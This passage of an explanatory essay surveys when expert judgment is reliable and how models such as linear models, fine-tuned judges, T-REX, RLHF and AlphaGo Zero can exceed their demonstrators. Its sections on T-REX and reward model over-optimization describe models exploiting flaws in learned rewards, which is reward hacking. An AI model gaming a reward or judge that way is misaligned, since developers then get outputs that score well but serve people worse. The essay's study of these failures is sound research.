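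Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions, because burning buildings behave in fairly regular ways and a commander soon sees whether a decision worked. People who pick shares or forecast distant political events don't, however long they have done it. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who felt patients' tongues to predict who would develop typhoid. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor was spreading the disease with unwashed hands.

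The table applies the two conditions to some of the judgments discussed so far.

| Judgment | Do visible signs predict the outcome? | When does the expert find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a chess move loses a piece | Yes | Within a few moves |
| Whether a bug fix works | Mostly | Within minutes, if someone runs it |
| Whether code will be easy to maintain | Partly | Months later, if the reviewer is still there |
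| Whether a paper will influence its field | Weakly | Years later, and seldom for rejected papers |
| Whether a safety proposal is worth pursuing | Unclear | After months if someone carries it out, otherwise never |

Mentors who choose between research proposals see what becomes of the ones they pick but rarely learn how the others would have turned out. A mentor who always rejects a certain kind of idea gets no evidence that this is a mistake. Many of TASTE's researchers also hadn't been in the field long enough to see many projects through. The low agreement in their first judgments is to be expected under these conditions and doesn't show that they lacked knowledge of the subject.

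Kahneman and Klein also warned that people can feel as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one. Similarly, in TASTE, agreement before discussion was only 59% when confidence was strong, compared with 56% when it was weak. Confidence became informative only after the researchers had explained their judgments to someone who might object.

An expert can be reliable on one question and not on another, and often won't notice where the boundary lies. A maintainer who has fixed hundreds of crashes can probably be trusted on whether a change will cause one, but may be little better than a newcomer at predicting whether the team will regret the change in five years. A dataset that records only "accept" or "reject" mixes the two judgments. A dataset developer could ask for them separately and check some of the predictions once the outcomes are known.

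## Can a model of expert judgment judge better than the experts?

A statistical model of an expert's verdicts can judge better than the expert, even if the data used to build it don't show which verdicts were right. Psychologists showed this more than fifty years ago with simple equations. The improvement is usually small, and much of it comes from the model applying the same rule every time. Language models trained on a field's publication record have since beaten a panel of journal editors by a wider margin, but in a test that favoured the models.

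### Replacing a clinician with an equation

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists about 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists used each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, to rate how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, on an 11-step scale. Goldberg could check these ratings against the patients' existing diagnoses.

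For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the equation that came closest to reproducing that person's ratings:

$$\text{rating} \approx b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{11}x_{11}$$

The $x$'s are a patient's scores, and the $b$'s are the weights the psychologist seemed to give them. This step does not use the diagnoses. Goldberg then used the equation's output in place of the psychologist's own rating, a procedure known as bootstrapping.

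A clear advantage of the equation is that it gives identical profiles the same rating. A psychologist might rate a profile 8 on Monday and an identical one 6 when tired on Friday afternoon. Nothing about the patients explains the difference, so it can only make the ratings less accurate.

The table shows the validity of each method, measured as the correlation between its ratings and the diagnoses.

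| Method | Validity |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | .28 |
| Equation fitted to a typical psychologist | .31 |
| Equation fitted to the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | .33 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | .35 |
| Best psychologist | .39 |
| Best equation fitted to a psychologist | .43 |
| Formula based on actual diagnoses | .44 |

The equation was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the equations to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the equations were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

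The average of the psychologists' ratings was more accurate than a model of a typical psychologist, and slightly more accurate than a model of the average itself. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so a model could remove little more. But averaging requires every psychologist to rate every patient, while a model needs only one psychologist's ratings of a sample of patients.

The formula in the bottom row, which adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, beat every psychologist. Modelling a typical psychologist raised validity by .03, while switching to this formula raised it by .16. Goldberg therefore recommended modelling the expert only where nobody has reliable records of outcomes.

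### The lens model equation

The *lens model* treats a judge as someone who sees the world only through a set of cues, such as the MMPI scores. Its equation splits the judge's validity, $r_a$, into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome. It describes the task, whoever is judging.
- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's own ratings. It is 1 for a judge who follows such a rule perfectly.
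- $G$ is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high if the judge's weights lead to much the same ratings as the best weights.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained in the outcome and in the ratings. It is positive if the judge has noticed real patterns that a weighted sum can't express, such as a score that matters only when another is high.

The equation fitted to the judge follows its own rule perfectly and ignores every other pattern. Its $R_s$ is 1, so the second term disappears and its validity is $G R_e$. It beats the judge when

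$$G\,R_e\,(1-R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from the weighted sum, and the right side is the accuracy gained from patterns outside it. For the typical psychologist, $G$ was .68, $R_e$ was .46, $R_s$ was .77 and $C$ was .08. The loss is about .07 and the gain about .05, so the equation is more accurate than the judge by a little under .03.

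With the other terms unchanged, $C$ would have to reach about .13 for the psychologist to match the model's accuracy. Clinicians at the time believed that the MMPI had to be read as a pattern, which, if true, would have given them an advantage over any weighted sum. They did pick up some real patterns, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than those patterns raised it.

For the average of all 29 psychologists, $C$ was .13 and $R_s$ was .89. Averaging cancels random variation but keeps any pattern that many of the psychologists noticed, including those a weighted sum would lose. This explains why the average slightly outperformed its own model.

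An equation also reproduces the errors that come from the judge's mistaken beliefs. If all the psychologists had given too much weight to one score, every equation fitted to their judgments would have done the same. Bootstrapping shares this limit with low-temperature sampling from a language model, which removes random errors but keeps systematic ones.

### Did the equations capture any insight?

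The usual explanation for bootstrapping was that experts have sound principles but apply them inconsistently. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes showed that the results didn't require especially sound principles.

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan had replaced the experts' weights with random ones. They put all the cues on a common scale and arranged them so that a higher value always predicted a higher outcome. They then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each dataset. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

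| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from the MMPI | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' first-year grades | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |

In the Illinois study, 80 graduate students predicted other graduate students' grades from ten facts about them, such as test scores and peer ratings. Replacing each judge with a model of that judge, a method called bootstrapping, raised the average validity from .33 to .50. Random weights reached .51 and equal weights .60, so the improvement did not require the judges' own weights.

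In the lens model, $G$ measures how good a model's weights are. It is the model's validity divided by the validity of the best possible weights. For the psychologists' models, $G$ is .67, compared with .65 for random weights. For the Illinois judges it is .72, compared with .74, and for the Oregon admissions committee it is .46, compared with .72. The psychologists' weights were therefore barely better than random ones, and the committee's seem to have been worse, though the committee's own validity of .19 comes from only 23 students.

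Random weights do well because different weighted sums usually rank cases similarly. For example, if two unrelated cues, $X$ and $Y$, are on the same scale, the sums $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of .80, even though each gives more weight to a different cue. The correlation is higher if the cues tend to rise and fall together. Equal weights do better than a typical random set because they amount to an average over all the random sets, in which the errors cancel.

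Consistency therefore accounts for most of what bootstrapping achieved in these studies. But somebody still had to choose the cues and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and Dawes argued that experts excel at this. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They recorded features of each biopsy, then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did.

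This is a good argument for having experts score separate features of a piece of work, as the rubrics in the training-data market do, and combining the scores mechanically. It applies best when each feature either always makes the work better or always makes it worse. Adding a check for an empty list improves some functions and breaks others, so giving "has a check" a fixed weight would not be a good way to score bug fixes.

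### Where the equations don't win

Dawes knew of only one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models of them 72%. A later reanalysis rescaled some ratios that had very uneven distributions with a few extreme values, and 72% of the models then beat the officers they were based on. Neither the officers nor the models did especially well, since comparing each firm's assets with its liabilities was right 80% of the time.

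Later reviews found more exceptions. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, combined 31 studies and found that models of judges had an average validity .07 higher than the judges' own. The gain was .12 in education and .04 in psychology, but only .01 in medicine. In business, the judges outperformed their models by .03.

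They also estimated that the gain would be much larger, .23, without measurement error. That figure is too high because it compares the models' corrected validity, .62, with the judges' uncorrected validity, .39. Using the judges' corrected validity, .45, reduces the gain to .17. Business judges again come out .03 ahead.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked at 52 tasks from 35 studies and again found an average gain of .07. Most of the studies were the same, so this is not independent confirmation. The models did better on 42 tasks. On the other ten, they tied or lost:

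- Four weather forecasters did exactly as well as their models at predicting temperature and rainfall. Their temperature forecasts had a correlation of .96 with the actual temperatures, so the models had little to improve.
- Managers choosing life insurance salesmen beat their models by .08, and lie detector examiners beat theirs by .06.
- In one study, clinicians who estimated patients' intelligence from inkblot tests beat their models by .14 to .17.

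The weather forecasters fit Kahneman and Klein's account of when intuition deserves trust, because the weather follows regular patterns and forecasters soon find out whether they were right. The other exceptions are harder to explain, and some may be due to chance, since many of these studies had few judges.

It is also unclear whether experts benefit less than beginners. In the simple analysis, the gain was .03 for experts and .12 for novices, but correcting for measurement error reversed the order. Only one of the studies tested both groups on the same tasks. Both reviews also left out studies in which judges could learn from feedback, so they provide little evidence about how a model would compare with an expert who was still improving.

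### Learning a field's judgment from its journals

Before a regression can judge a research proposal, somebody has to turn the proposal into numbers, and much of the expertise may lie in that step. A language model can learn directly from the text, and from a whole profession's decisions instead of one person's ratings.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, sorted the journals in each of eight fields into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". They turned published articles into short research pitches that included the main question and theoretical framing, but no methods, results, authors or journal name. They then fine-tuned models to predict the tier from the pitch. The training data contained about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field, and the test used articles published after June 2025.

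In management research, the study compared the models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and with 174 junior researchers. The test had 120 pitches, 30 from each tier, so guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Pitches placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 leading models, March 2026 | 31.1% |
| Average junior researcher | 31.7% |
| Average expert | 36.2% |
| Best of the 11 leading models | 38.8% |
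| Majority of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority of experts | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The best score came from Qwen3-4B, a small model that took about an hour to train on one processor. The majority figures leave out pitches with tied votes, and the experts tied on 31 of the 120.

In the other fields, the best fine-tuned model's scores ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The models were also right more often when they were more confident. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time on average across the eight fields. The experts' confidence did not reliably show when they were right.

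#### Direct answers and trained reasoning

Gong and colleagues also trained a management model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reasoning its way to the right tier. It scored 40.3%, far below the models that learned to give the tier directly. Reasoning didn't help an untrained model either. Across all eight fields, GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% when it reasoned at length and 32.3% when it answered immediately.

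They suggest that this kind of judgment is tacit, so putting it into words makes it worse. That would fit the surgeons who could not describe much of what they did. But the experiment tested one reinforcement learning setup on a few thousand examples, and another project made reasoning work with far more data.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had received many more citations than the other. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one paper. It received a reward if that paper had more citations. In testing, it saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

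The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Peer review scores at the ICLR conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

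The model had learned something that carried over to later papers, other fields and other measures of success. It also improved by about ten percentage points on pairs matched by author and institution, so it was not just recognizing work from famous laboratories.

But GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test. The gap of 1.1 points on 1,000 pairs is too small to show which model is better. Tong and colleagues mainly compare their judge with other language models, so the results don't show that the judge outperforms scientists.

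#### How far the skill carries over

The management models did better on some transfer tests than others. Gong and colleagues replaced the test pitches with shorter statements of each idea, which left out much of the theory and the language about the work's contribution. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. But GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model that had done slightly better on the full pitches, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. It had apparently imitated expert judgment by relying on surface features of the writing that the shorter statements removed.

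On the other seven fields, the management models averaged 37.9% accuracy for GPT-4.1 and 32.4% for Qwen3-4B. The model that did best on the management test had therefore learned little that applied to the other fields.

Training on articles from 2015 to 2020 instead of recent ones lowered another model's score from 58.3% to 46.7%. The model rated too many pitches "exceptional", perhaps because the top journals had become harder to get into. A developer who trains a judge on old decisions will have to update it as standards change.

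### Are these models better judges than the editors?

In the management study, the fine-tuned models were clearly better than the experts at guessing which tier of journal published an idea, but it is less clear that they were better at recognizing good ideas.

One reason is that the four tiers have no natural boundaries. A judge who ranked all 120 pitches perfectly but never used the top or bottom tier could score at most 50%. Several leading models had this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest tier.

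Testing with pairs avoids the problem, because the judge only has to say which of two pitches appeared in the better journal. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 chose correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 78.7% for GPT-5.2 and 76.0% for GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore improved accuracy by eight points on this test rather than thirty, so most of what looked like poor taste in the models without fine-tuning was ignorance of where the field sets its cutoffs.

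The experts may have had the same difficulty. They agreed little on exact tiers but moderately on which pitches were better. They rated pitches one at a time, so the study did not measure how well they compare pairs.

The experts also worked under worse conditions than the models. The models were trained on 4,479 labelled pitches in the test's exact format, while the experts had only written criteria. Editors normally read a full paper, but here they saw a summary without methods or results, and the typical expert spent about two minutes on each. Each pitch received only about three expert ratings.

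More ratings would probably have helped only a little. The junior researchers supplied about 21 ratings per pitch, and their majority was right 40.8% of the time, compared with 36.1% for junior panels as small as the expert panels. Going from three voters to 21 should have made a much larger difference if their errors had been independent.

The training labels are also only a proxy for the quality of an idea. A journal's tier reflects the average reputation of what it publishes, so a weak paper in a famous journal still counts as "exceptional". Journals within a field also differ in the topics and framings they tend to publish, and a model could score well by recognizing those patterns without judging the idea. Gong and colleagues reply that models without fine-tuning would then do better than chance, since their pretraining data covers the same journals. But a model can recognize a topic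 without associating it with a tier, and fine-tuning would teach it that association.

Citations have different faults. Papers in crowded areas and papers on methods that many people can use tend to get more of them, and they can take years to arrive. Tong and colleagues also left out pairs with similar citation counts, which removes the closest decisions. A model that predicts citations well could still steer researchers towards work that is already popular.

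It could also pass that preference on to other models. Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of their judge to train a model to propose research ideas. Other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, but nobody carried the ideas out. Doing so can change how ideas compare. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a study of an earlier set of ideas, in which expert researchers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared after researchers carried out both sets.

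The experts' 41.6% is still not a good score. Deciding which journal a paper belongs in is part of an editor's job, and a model that does it more accurately could be useful. Gong and colleagues propose using the model to sort submissions, with people handling the cases where its confidence is low.

### Judging experiments by their results

Two studies from 2026 test judgment against experimental results rather than expert opinion or publication records. Neither trains a model to imitate particular experts, so they show how well general models judge by that standard.

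In the TasteVal test, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human experts. People and models used the same AI agent to code and run their experiments on a single processor, and each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each problem. The experts spent between 4 and 16 paid hours reading about their subject before they started, so they were better prepared than the editors who had two minutes per pitch. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

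This is stronger evidence of good judgment than agreement with a label, because a bad experiment wastes computing time regardless of anyone's opinion of it. But the multiplier counts only time spent running experiments, and the model could think for as long as the overall time limit allowed. Even so, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as one by an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn note that they designed the problems to give quick feedback and be easy to check, which may make the models look better than they would in other research.

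The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months. The time models need to reach the experts' level is therefore shrinking faster than their results are improving beyond it.

#### Choosing among their own ideas

Kanke tested an earlier stage of research, before anyone has set a problem or obtained results. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. Each model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies. Another AI agent then tried to run every experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones, so it was possible to see what a better choice would have found.

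AI reviewers judged 194 of 415 proposed experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. When one paper gave a mathematical argument that its method was correct, the four larger models all first proposed the same check of that argument, whether they worked alone or as a team.

The models were worse at choosing among their ideas than at generating them. Their top choice matched the reviewers' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the first experiment the model had written down. Although the models had searched the literature and developed the ideas, their predictions were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five proposals.

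A prediction that comes true doesn't necessarily indicate a good experiment. For one paper, four proposals tested almost the same claim, and all four results supported it. Three proposals required a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth required eight and failed. Two of the models that proposed the least obvious experiments also set stricter thresholds and met them less often.

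This doesn't contradict TasteVal, where the problem stayed the same while new results came in. TASTE, which used a human answer key, found a similar weakness in choosing between proposals. But in Kanke's study AI reviewers judged value, and they may share blind spots with the models they were judging.

### Learning one expert's taste

A research group may want a model that judges as its best researcher would, not as the whole field does. The idea of modeling a judge dates back to at least 1923, when Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, suggested using linear equations to work out what a corn judge was considering. Goldberg used 29 equations to do the same for psychologists, and his results point to two difficulties.

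The first difficulty is choosing which expert to copy. The best equation modeling a psychologist's judgments had a validity of .43 and the worst .16, but Goldberg found no reliable way to tell them apart without the diagnoses. The most consistent psychologists were no more accurate than the others. Psychologists who agreed closely with the group had equations about as good as the group's average rating, while those who disagreed with it had equations that were either much better or much worse. Training a model on a researcher with unusual taste is therefore risky, and only later outcomes can show whether it was a good choice.

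The other difficulty is getting enough verdicts. According to Dawes, a regression needs 15 to 20 cases for each cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. With 11 cues, that means at least 165 cases. The researchers in TASTE scored only about 54 proposals each. A language model can respond to far more than 11 features of a proposal, so a few dozen verdicts will fit many different accounts of what the researcher values.

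A group can reduce what it has to learn by separating facts from preferences. Dawes describes how two researchers did this in Denver in the 1970s, when the police wanted a new type of bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides had been arguing for or against particular bullets. The researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those points alone. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each point mattered, so the researchers weighted them equally. The city adopted the resulting bullet, which stopped an attacker more reliably than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury.

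The exact weights mattered less than they had seemed to in the argument. All but eight of the bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, so any sensible set of weights would have led to one of those eight.

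## How can training take a model past its demonstrators?

Training can take a model past its demonstrators if it rewards the model for how well its attempts turn out rather than how closely they match an expert's. When the model happens to find a better move than the expert's, this training makes that move more likely, whereas training it to copy the expert would count the move as an error.

The difficulty in training a model past its demonstrators is scoring its outputs. Developers can infer what the demonstrators were trying to achieve, train a scoring model on people's comparisons, or check the results directly.

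### Working out what the demonstrator wanted

A beginner can play a video game badly and still make the game's aim obvious. Researchers use *inverse reinforcement learning* to try to infer that aim from a record of play and express it as a reward for each situation. They can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a program on that reward, and the program may play better than the demonstrator did.

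Early methods rarely got far past the demonstrator, because they inferred a reward under which the demonstrations were nearly optimal. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which instead infers a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. T-REX needs demonstrations ranked from worst to best, but all of them can be poor.

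A neural network gives each screen of the game a reward, and the rewards in a stretch of play add up to a total. If demonstrations $i$ and $j$ have totals $J_i$ and $J_j$, the predicted chance that $j$ is the better one is

$$P(j \text{ better than } i) = \frac{e^{J_j}}{e^{J_i} + e^{J_j}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the true ranking as probable as possible. Suppose three players of Breakout, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, break 5, 10 and 20 bricks. A reward of one point per brick fits that ranking. It also gives 200 bricks a higher score than 20, although nobody in the data came close to 200.

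Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they made 12 demonstrations by saving a reinforcement learning program at different stages of its training. They hid the on-screen score from the reward network but used the true scores to rank the demonstrations. The table compares T-REX with a form of behaviour cloning that also learns only from the screens. Both sets of results are averages from the best of three training runs.

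| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, and cloning never did. But an inferred goal can be wrong. In Pong, the reward network gave higher rewards to long, close games, perhaps because the better demonstrations lasted longer. The very high Q\*bert score came from a trick that lures an enemy off the edge of the board, which the program could repeat indefinitely. No demonstration contained the trick, and the learned reward predicted true scores poorly in that game, so some of this success was luck.

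The ranking adds information that demonstrations alone lack, but in practice it will contain mistakes. When crowd workers ranked the demonstrations, they ordered 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game. Trained on those rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. When trained on recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score, it beat the best player in three of five games.

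#### A clumsy joystick

Sometimes demonstrators know what to do but their equipment limits them. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) had people steer a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along one axis at a time. To reach something above and to the left, the operator has to move the arm up, switch modes and then move it left, even though the arm can move in both directions at once.

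A clone reproduces the operator's stop-start movements. To avoid this, the researchers trained a network $f$ to estimate how close a situation is to the goal. In a demonstration of length $T$, the target for $f$ at step $t$ is $\delta^{T-t}$, where $\delta$ is slightly below 1, so the target rises to 1 at the end. The learner's reward for each move is the increase in $f$. Since $f$ depends on where the arm is and not on how the operator moved it, the learner can use any movement that makes progress.

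An earlier version of this method set the target to zero for every situation outside the demonstrations, which discouraged shortcuts. When a journey starts and ends in situations where the network's estimates are reliable, Li and colleagues instead give the unfamiliar situations in between values that rise smoothly from one end to the other. They test whether an estimate is reliable by running the network several times with random parts switched off and checking whether the estimate changes.

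In a simple grid world, the demonstrator went along the top row and down the right side. The learner could also move diagonally, and it cut straight across to the goal. None of the other methods tested found that route.

On the real arm, the learner finished a pick-and-place task in 11 seconds (12 in an earlier version of the paper), while the clone took 100. Most of this improvement came from removing the joystick's limitations, so it is weak evidence that a learner can exceed what an expert knows. The method also needs a task with a recognizable end state, such as picking up a block, so it wouldn't work for writing a persuasive memo.

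### Learning a judge from comparisons

People can often tell which of two pieces of work is better even when they couldn't have produced either. A judge model trained on their comparisons might therefore help another model learn to produce work that no demonstrator could.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried this on short summaries of Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned a model on summaries by the people who had written the posts. Paid workers then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and a second model learned to predict their verdicts. This learned judge gives each summary a score $r$, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first:

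$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A summary that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the first model to write higher-scoring summaries, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior.

People preferred the resulting summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, even though the model had only 1.3 billion parameters. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to copy the posters' summaries, the rate was 43%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with the judge, it was about 65% after adjusting for summary length.

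By this measure, the models outperformed their demonstrators. But the demonstrators were Reddit users adding a line or two to a post, and their summaries are easier to beat than expert work. The experiment also doesn't show that money spent on comparisons improves a model more than the same money spent on demonstrations. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, and the researchers couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality summaries.

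The judge was also biased towards longer summaries. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the judge preferred it only 63% of the time.

#### Pushing a judge too far

Training against a learned judge also rewards a model for finding the judge's mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized models more strongly against an early judge, the summaries got better at first and then worse, an effect called *over-optimization*. Eventually, the judge's scores were inversely related to people's preferences.

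*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect. Having people assess so many versions of a model would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a large reward model, a model trained to rate outputs, as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the large one, then optimized a model against a small reward model and tracked how the true score changed.

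One way to optimize is to write $n$ answers and keep the one the small judge scores highest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting policy and the original one is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of that number, the improvement in the true score is roughly

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much the first bit of optimization helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the judge's errors reduce that benefit. The improvement is greatest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the improvement followed a slightly different curve that also rose and then fell.

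For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, keeping the best of 16 answers improves the true score by 0.90 and keeping the best of 148 improves it by 1.00, but keeping the best of 60,000 improves it by only 0.66. A developer who watched only the small judge's scores would miss the decline.

Larger judges and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance.

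The decline in true quality suggests that the judge makes larger errors on unusual answers, and that optimization leads the model to those answers. If each score were instead the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scores would select partly for quality and partly for luck. True quality would then rise more slowly than the scores, but it would still rise.

#### How much more data helps

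Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified setting, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If people make $M$ comparisons, the model may drift from its starting point by a divergence of at most $K$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, then

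$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Extra comparisons therefore bring rapidly diminishing returns. If every answer is relevant and drift isn't the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only 38%. The formula also implies that developers should let a model drift further as they collect more comparisons, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

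The pattern fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter model judged the answers in place of people. But the theory assumes that the pool of answers is fixed and that whoever picks the pairs doesn't know which answers are good. It doesn't cover repeated rounds in which people compare an improved model's new answers. Like DAgger, such rounds collect human judgments on situations the learner has reached.

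### Scoring by results

A developer doesn't need a learned judge for a checkable task such as a board game, where the rules decide who has won. One network in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, first learned to predict experts' moves. It then improved by playing against itself, which changed the training goal from predicting moves to winning (Silver, 2016).

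Copying human moves took AlphaGo only part of the way. According to *AlphaGo*, a set of lecture notes, the network trained only on human games chose the expert's move about 57% of the time and played like a strong amateur.

AlphaGo Zero, its successor, used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain how it learned from a random start:

1. A network suggests moves and estimates who will win.
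2. A search program uses those suggestions to look ahead, which produces stronger moves than the network's own.
3. The program plays games against itself this way, and the network learns to predict the moves and the winner.
4. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger.

AlphaGo Zero's network still learns to predict better moves than its own, but those moves come from the program's own search, which gets stronger every round. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

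AlphaGo Zero's network matched human professionals' moves only about half the time. The network trained to copy human experts predicted their moves more accurately but was much worse at Go. The two match rates come from different sets of games, so the exact gap means little, but ranking the networks by their agreement with experts would have put the weaker player first. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero also created new moves, which would lower its score in such a ranking.

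#### Reasoning without worked examples

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the same principle to language models. It trained R1-Zero on questions in mathematics, programming and logic without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. DeepSeek argued that human examples cap a model's performance and may prevent it from finding better ways to reason that people don't use.

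The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded correct answers and the required layout, but ignored how the model had reached the answer. The training method then compared each attempt's reward, $r_i$, with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the tokens in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right layout. If four are correct, each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

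During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, although its post-training included no examples of this.

R1-Zero's base model had already trained on a huge amount of text, so R1-Zero still learned mathematics partly from people. But its result shows that post-training doesn't always need expert demonstrations. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on automatically checked answers as the dominant way to post-train reasoning models.

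### New ability, or old answers made likelier?

Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, investigated this with a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

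$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

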